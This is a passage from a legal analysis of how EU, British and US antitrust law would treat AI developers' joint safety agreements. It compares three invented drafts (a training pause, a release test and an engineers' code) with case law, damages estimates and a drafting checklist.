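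Hua and Belfield mentioned *Wouters* in a footnote as another way to avoid the prohibition, but noted that the bar's rule had a public-law character that a private agreement lacks. The Court has since narrowed this option by holding, in three sports cases decided on 21 December 2023, including *European Superleague* and *International Skating Union*, that the public-interest argument is not available for by-object restrictions. Such restrictions can be defended only under the exemption in Article 101(3).

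The skating case also matters for any board that developers control. The International Skating Union organised its own competitions and could ban skaters for life if they entered a rival's event without its approval. The Court objected that no clear, objective and non-discriminatory criteria limited this power. A developer-controlled board that could keep a competitor's model off the market would have the same defect if it did not publish its criteria.

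### Football clubs in a pandemic

In *CD Tondela and Others* (April 2026), the Court of Justice of the EU considered how much difference an emergency makes. When the pandemic stopped Portuguese football in March 2020, the clubs feared that players would cancel their contracts and join rivals. The presidents of the First Division clubs met by video on 7 April and announced that no club would hire a player who had left another because of the pandemic. Some Second Division clubs joined them the next day, declaring that since their problems were common, the response "must necessarily also be joint", an argument much like the one developers now make about AI.

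The clubs had acted in public and in a real crisis, but the Portuguese competition authority suspended their agreement seven weeks later. In 2022 it ruled that the agreement restricted competition by object, and the clubs appealed.

According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (2026), judges must examine an agreement's content, its economic and legal context, and its aims. A pandemic alone does not justify an exception, but the Portuguese court must take it into account. The Court noted that the clubs had also aimed to support competition by keeping teams stable so that the season could resume. It left the Portuguese court to decide whether the agreement was a by-object restriction. If that court finds that it was not, the clubs can try to show that the agreement was a suitable, necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate public interest.

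Lawyers have drawn different lessons from the ruling. Ashurst, a law firm, stresses that the public-interest test still does not apply to by-object restrictions. White & Case's *Offside on hiring* emphasises that context can take an agreement out of that category. A hostile headline on the blog Derecho Mercantil España summed up the judgment as "cartels are prohibited except if they are benign cartels".

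That headline overstates what the clubs won, but *Tondela* does give developers an argument they lacked in 2021. They could say that a short pause after a serious incident has to be understood in light of that incident. But the clubs restricted hiring so that matches between them could resume, while developers would be restricting what they compete on. Developers would therefore need a second aim that benefits competition, such as keeping the market open after an accident.

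### British law

Britain kept Article 101's structure when it left the EU. The Competition Act 1998, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces, has its own prohibition and an exemption with nearly identical conditions.

The CMA issued its Green Agreements Guidance in October 2023. For most environmental agreements, it counts only the benefits to buyers of the product. For climate change agreements, it counts the benefits to all British consumers, because it regards climate change as an exceptional threat. In the earlier example, a climate agreement that cost buyers £100 million and saved the whole population £500 million could pass. Developers can argue that advanced AI is a comparable threat, but the CMA limited this exception to climate change and left other social goals out of the guidance.

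The guidance also lets companies ask the CMA for informal advice on a draft environmental agreement, and the CMA publishes its answer. The Fairtrade Foundation received the first one in 2023, on a plan for supermarkets to commit to longer-term purchases of Fairtrade products. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies address those it raises, the CMA does not expect to take enforcement action against them, provided they withheld nothing relevant, but customers can still sue. The offer does not cover AI safety agreements, but a developer can still ask.

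Two features of British law increase the risks. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years for some agreements between competitors, including agreements to limit production. They commit no offence if the companies tell customers beforehand or publish the details in an official gazette, so a secret pause would be far more dangerous for executives than a disclosed one. Consumers can also bring class actions that cover everyone who does not opt out. Hua and Belfield cited a then-pending claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million people. It settled in 2025 for £200 million, so the amount claimed may be a poor guide to what a company will pay.

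Developers should expect the two authorities to work together. Mayer Brown's *Formalising The Familiar* (2026) describes an agreement, published in October, under which the CMA and its EU counterparts may coordinate parallel investigations. Cooperation remains voluntary, but it already happens. For example, the CMA and the European Commission issued their decisions in the vehicle-recycling case on the same day.

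### Whom to ask in Brussels

The washing-machine makers notified their agreement and received a formal exemption. The EU abolished that procedure in 2004, and companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions. Constantin concludes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver.

That is true of a formal exemption, but developers can still ask for informal guidance. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* reports that the European Commission revived the practice that year, after a long period in which it seemed to have ended, and invited companies with novel initiatives to apply. Two of the three pieces of guidance issued in 2025 concerned sustainability, and the third concerned joint negotiation of patent licences. Informal guidance does not bind national courts, so it has much the same limits as an American business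 review letter. The Commission can also declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the public interest requires it, though it appears never to have used this power.

European officials have been friendlier to pacing than American ones. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that in September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace the frontier. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said he knew of no contact from Anthropic about its proposal. The EU's top antitrust official seemed less enthusiastic about pacing. The headline of Perlman (2026), *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, suggests a view close to that of the US Supreme Court in *Professional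 Engineers*.

A president's invitation is no defence to a fine, and neither authority appears to have issued guidance on safety agreements between AI developers. The Competition and Markets Authority's *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), from November, concerns consumer protection, but it is relevant to a certificate because it states that information given to consumers about an AI product must be clear and not misleading. A developer that advertised a safety certificate while leaving out a serious failure could therefore break British consumer law, even if the agreement behind the certificate was lawful.

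Since Hua and Belfield wrote, the EU has also turned its proposed AI Act into law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. They can do this without agreeing with each other, so compliance raises no problem under Article 101. But in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts points out that the Act generally does not cover pre-market testing or models that a developer uses only for internal research. Developers who agreed on rules for these activities could not claim that the Act required them to. Huijts thinks they could still discuss common safety standards, provided the standards do not stop smaller companies from entering the market or growing.

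Drafters may be able to keep a promise about releases outside EU and British law by stating that each party remains free to launch in the EU and Britain whenever it likes. They cannot exempt those markets from a pause in training, because a model that nobody has trained is unavailable everywhere, including there.

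## Compare three draft agreements

The design choices affect one another, so drafters should test them together on a complete text. The three drafts below are invented, as are the five developers, who together make 85% of US sales of frontier models. Draft C uses the same safety test as Draft B.

| | Draft A: pause | Draft B: release test | Draft C: engineers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Safety research needs time to catch up | Buyers cannot test for the danger themselves | Engineers can judge safety better than their clients |
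| Scope | All five stop training above a set compute level for six months | No party releases a model that fails a published test for one dangerous capability until its safeguards pass; release follows at once on passing; the promise expires after 12 months | Members may not work on a system that fails the test |
| Governance | The five developers decide together | An independent body writes and applies the test; any developer may join | A professional society's ethics committee |
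| Sanctions | Each may resume if another does | The body publishes breaches | Expulsion from the society |
| Information | Developers report training schedules to each other | Only the body sees results; it tells each developer whether its own model passed | Nothing passes between developers |
| Government review | None | Notice under the research statute and a request for a business review letter | None |

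The probabilities given below are rough judgments, because no court has yet classified an AI safety agreement.

### Draft A

There is perhaps a three in four chance that a court would condemn Draft A per se, because companies with most of the market would be promising to stop making a product for a fixed period, and no joint work depends on that promise. A plaintiff would attack the halt first, because a developer that could prove its next model safe after two months would still have to wait another four.

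A court might not apply the per se rule, because the compute level limits an input and the developers could keep improving smaller models. Judges are also slow to extend the rule to new industries. But avoiding it would not help these developers much, because their only stated reason for the agreement is that competition leaves too little time for safety, which is very close to the defence that failed in *Professional Engineers*. They have perhaps a one in ten chance of winning on the merits.

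The plaintiff could base a second claim on the schedule reports. Even if none of the five had planned a larger training run in those six months, so the halt changed nothing, the plaintiff could still argue that exchanging schedules in itself harmed competition.

Deleting a clause would not repair Draft A. Without the reports, the halt would remain but nobody could verify it. If the developers kept only the reports, five competitors would still be telling each other when to expect their next models. Their best hope for a pause like this is to persuade the federal government to start and supervise it under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

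### Draft B

A court would probably judge Draft B under the rule of reason (perhaps 85% likely). The draft sets a minimum standard, independent experts apply it, and a model can go on sale as soon as it passes. Felstead quotes Judge Easterbrook in *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), who wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". The developers do combine their efforts on a common test, but this is a modest joint activity compared with a shared factory. A plaintiff would argue that the test is incidental and that the developers have really agreed to withhold products.

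The plaintiff would therefore first attack the words "until its safeguards pass", which could amount to a 12-month ban if nobody knows how to build adequate safeguards.

Signing separate contracts with the testing body would not remove the problem. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had bought pricing software from the same company. Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI agreements beyond price fixing* explains that the software relied largely on public data and the hotels did not have to follow its recommendations. Under Draft B, by contrast, each developer must obey the result. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia revived a similar case against Atlantic City casinos in July 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The casinos allegedly largely followed the software's advice and knew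 that their competitors were also supplying non-public data. Draft B's developers would likewise know that their competitors were submitting unreleased models. Their best defense is that the body never uses one developer's results to advise another.

Keeping results confidential greatly reduces the antitrust risk of sharing information, but no fixed formula guarantees that an agreement is lawful. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that state attorneys general have asked the federal agencies to judge information sharing case by case instead of setting bright-line safe harbours.

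### Draft C

Draft C is the hardest to classify. A court is somewhat more likely to apply the rule of reason than the per se rule, perhaps by 60% to 40%. The code probably meets two of O'Keefe's three conditions, since a professional body issues it and it addresses buyers' lack of information. The remaining condition is that the rule does not directly affect price or the level of output, and it is doubtful that the code meets it if enough engineers join to stop a project.

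Read literally, the code also forbids engineers from adding the safeguards that would let a failing system pass. A plaintiff would attack that part first, arguing that the ban is much broader than its purpose requires. The society should exempt testing and repair from the ban.

Engineers could claim a federal antitrust exemption that developers cannot. It covers employees who jointly refuse to work, if they act in their own interest in a labour dispute and do not combine with employers or other outsiders. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals* (1982), the Supreme Court treated dockworkers' political refusal to handle Soviet cargo as a labour dispute, though it was applying a statute on injunctions. Engineers could argue that an order to build a dangerous system creates a dispute over working conditions. A professional society would find this argument harder to make, because its members may include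 managers and company founders. The argument would probably fail if the developers had encouraged the code.

A milder code would require engineers to object in writing but let them continue the work. O'Keefe mentions a 2016 opinion in which the engineers' ethics board held that an engineer working on driverless cars had to state a safety principle. Such a duty might not slow any developer down, and O'Keefe concedes that it is arguably not anticompetitive, since the engineer doesn't have to refuse the work.

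### Draft B under the rule of reason

Suppose the test measures whether a model breaks into other companies' networks without being instructed to. Over the year, the five developers submit ten models. Nine pass immediately, but the tenth fails. Its developer, which has 4 million subscribers, needs six weeks to add safeguards.

The plaintiff must first show a substantial anticompetitive effect. An 85% share makes it fairly easy to prove market power, though the developers would argue that the market also includes cheaper models that anyone can download. The plaintiff must still show that the agreement left buyers worse off. If all ten models had passed at once, the plaintiff could show almost no harm.

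The six-week delay is better evidence. In 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default-search agreements had held back innovation. According to The Legal 500, the consumers had no evidence that better search options would have been available without those agreements. The subscribers in this example can point to a finished model that its developer was ready to sell. They would probably meet the first burden, although the developers could argue that one delay among ten models is not a substantial effect.

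**The developers' justification.** The developers must then show how the agreement improves competition or what buyers get. Their case depends on which danger they chose to test for. Testing that prevents break-ins benefits the customers who would otherwise be sued over them. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would be much harder to justify, because it would mostly protect people outside the market.

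The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that favours strong enforcement, wants new federal guidelines to require defendants at this stage to prove their justification, show that it is not a pretext, and show that its benefit occurs in the same market as the harm. These are proposals, but developers should prepare evidence that would meet them.

Draft B's secrecy clause keeps the scores from buyers, even though the developers say that buyers lack information. The body should publish a model's score on the day the model comes out. Buyers could then compare the models that pass, and competitors would learn the score no sooner than anyone else.

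As a less restrictive alternative, the plaintiff would probably propose that the body publish every result, including failures, and let buyers decide. The developers could reply that this could help attackers, and that one customer's choice can harm another. For example, a bank that buys a safe model may still be attacked by an agent running on a model that failed. Because the bank is a buyer in the same market, protecting it is arguably a benefit to competition, but no court has accepted that argument for AI.

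A second proposal would be harder to answer. The developer could offer the failing model to verified security firms, which would use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Draft B forbids even this release. Access for a large group of legitimate customers might be the significantly less restrictive alternative that *Alston* requires. The parties should add this exception unless they can show that verified access would be dangerous.

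**Balancing.** A court in the Ninth Circuit would still compare harm with benefit. Suppose the new model is worth an extra $1 a month to each of the 4 million subscribers. A delay of one and a half months costs them $6 million. If the safeguards spare business customers 30 break-ins at an average cost of $300,000, the benefit is $9 million and the agreement passes, but it fails if they prevent only 15, because the benefit drops to $4.5 million. Real evidence would rarely be this precise, so a judge would rely heavily on experts' explanations of why the test works.

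As written, Draft B has perhaps a slightly better than even chance of surviving a full trial. Publishing scores on release and allowing verified access would raise that to about 70%.

### Change one clause at a time

Each change below applies to Draft B with those two repairs.

**Testing with a release calendar.** This draft adds a schedule that assigns each developer a month for its next major launch. A model that passes the test on 1 March may have to wait until June, and the test does not justify the three-month delay. There is perhaps a 70% chance that a court would judge the test under the rule of reason but condemn the calendar per se. The calendar would also make the test look like a cover for dividing up the year. A severability clause, which preserves the rest of a contract when one part is unlawful, might save the promise to test but would not remove that suspicion.

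**Members vote on thresholds.** The rule of reason would probably still apply, but the developers could no longer argue that independent experts set the thresholds. Suppose a model fails the test if more than 70% of its simulated attacks succeed. The leading developer's new model scores 65%, and its rivals' models score about 40%. Three of the five members could then lower the limit to 60% and keep the leader's model off the market. If their own next models scored 75%, they could vote to raise the limit to 80%. Either vote would help a plaintiff argue that safety was a pretext. Voting only before any model enters testing would reduce the risk, but members would still have a rough idea of how their own models were likely to score.

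**This draft would bar members from buying from non-members.** AI developers buy training data, testing software and computing power, so the clause could deprive an outsider of most of its customers. It would apply even to an outsider whose model had passed the test, so a court would see a group boycott unrelated to the safety standard, and the probability of per se treatment would rise to perhaps two in three. Limiting the ban to models that have failed the test would give it a safety reason, but the members would still be agreeing on whom to refuse to deal with.

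Deleting the 12-month limit would do less damage than adding any of these clauses. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason, but as the test aged, the developers would find it harder to show that the restriction was necessary.

### What the parties could owe

Suppose the five developers together have 20 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Over six months, the subscribers spend $2.4 billion. If the agreement reduces the value of the service by 5%, they lose $120 million. Trebling raises the damages to $360 million, and any one defendant may be liable for the full amount plus the plaintiffs' legal costs. This estimate leaves out businesses that buy access to the models for their own software.

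The 5% figure matters more than any other assumption. At 1%, the trebled total is $72 million, and at 10% it is $720 million. Judge Lin's ruling suggests that subscribers would struggle to prove any percentage if they could not show what they would have received instead. This is a serious problem under Draft A because the missing models were never trained. The loss would also come after the pause, when those models would have gone on sale. In the Draft B example, where a single model is delayed, the loss is $6 million, or $18 million after trebling.

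If the research statute applied, the developers would owe only single damages. The next table is based on the $120 million loss and the assumption that four developers settle for $30 million each.

| | Treble damages | Single damages |
|---|---|---|
| Total before settlements | $360 million | $120 million |
| Paid by the four that settle | $120 million | $120 million |
| Left for the fifth developer | $240 million | Nothing except any interest and costs |

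Single damages would therefore greatly reduce the pressure to settle first. But the statute probably would not cover Draft A's limit on training, Draft B's promise to withhold a model, or the engineers who wrote or enforced Draft C's code.

If the smallest developer has 1 million of the 20 million subscribers, it collects $120 million from them in six months, only a third of the possible judgment. The parties could agree in advance to divide any judgment by number of subscribers, which would reduce that developer's share to $18 million. Defendants in price-fixing cases often make such agreements after they are sued. A plaintiff might quote one made before the suit as evidence that the parties expected trouble, but a small developer would still be wise to ask for it.

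### Checklist for drafters and reviewers

Drafters should be able to answer each question before anyone signs. Reviewers should ask for the evidence and return the draft if they find a warning sign.

| Question | Evidence to keep | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Why can't each developer do this alone? | A description of the joint work and what it needs | The only reason is fear of losing customers |
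| How do buyers benefit? | Faults, repair costs and customers' failed tests | Every benefit goes to the public at large |
| What does the agreement stop or delay? | A list of every restriction, with a reason for each | A date, quota or compute limit that no test result can lift |
| Can a model pass? | A trial of the test and at least one workable safeguard | Nobody knows how to pass |
| Would something milder work? | Results from publication, staged release or verified access | The parties considered no alternatives |
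| Who decides? | Voting rules, financial interests and sources of funding | Developers can block a competitor's model |
| Can outsiders join or take the test? | Published conditions and fees based on size | Members may veto applicants or refuse to deal with outsiders |
| What happens after a breach? | A procedure for checking and publishing it | Competitors collect a fine or cut off supplies |
| Who learns what? | A log of exchanges and a list of forbidden subjects | Launch dates or training schedules reach competitors |
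| When does it end? | An expiry date and a fresh review before renewal | Renewal is automatic |
| Which authorities have seen it? | Notices, letters and advice on European and British law | The parties rely on an official's informal encouragement |
| Can the smallest party afford to lose? | A damages estimate and a plan for sharing a judgment | It assumes that it would owe only its market share |
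| Does the announcement match the text? | A final version approved by each party's lawyers | Executives call a testing agreement a slowdown |
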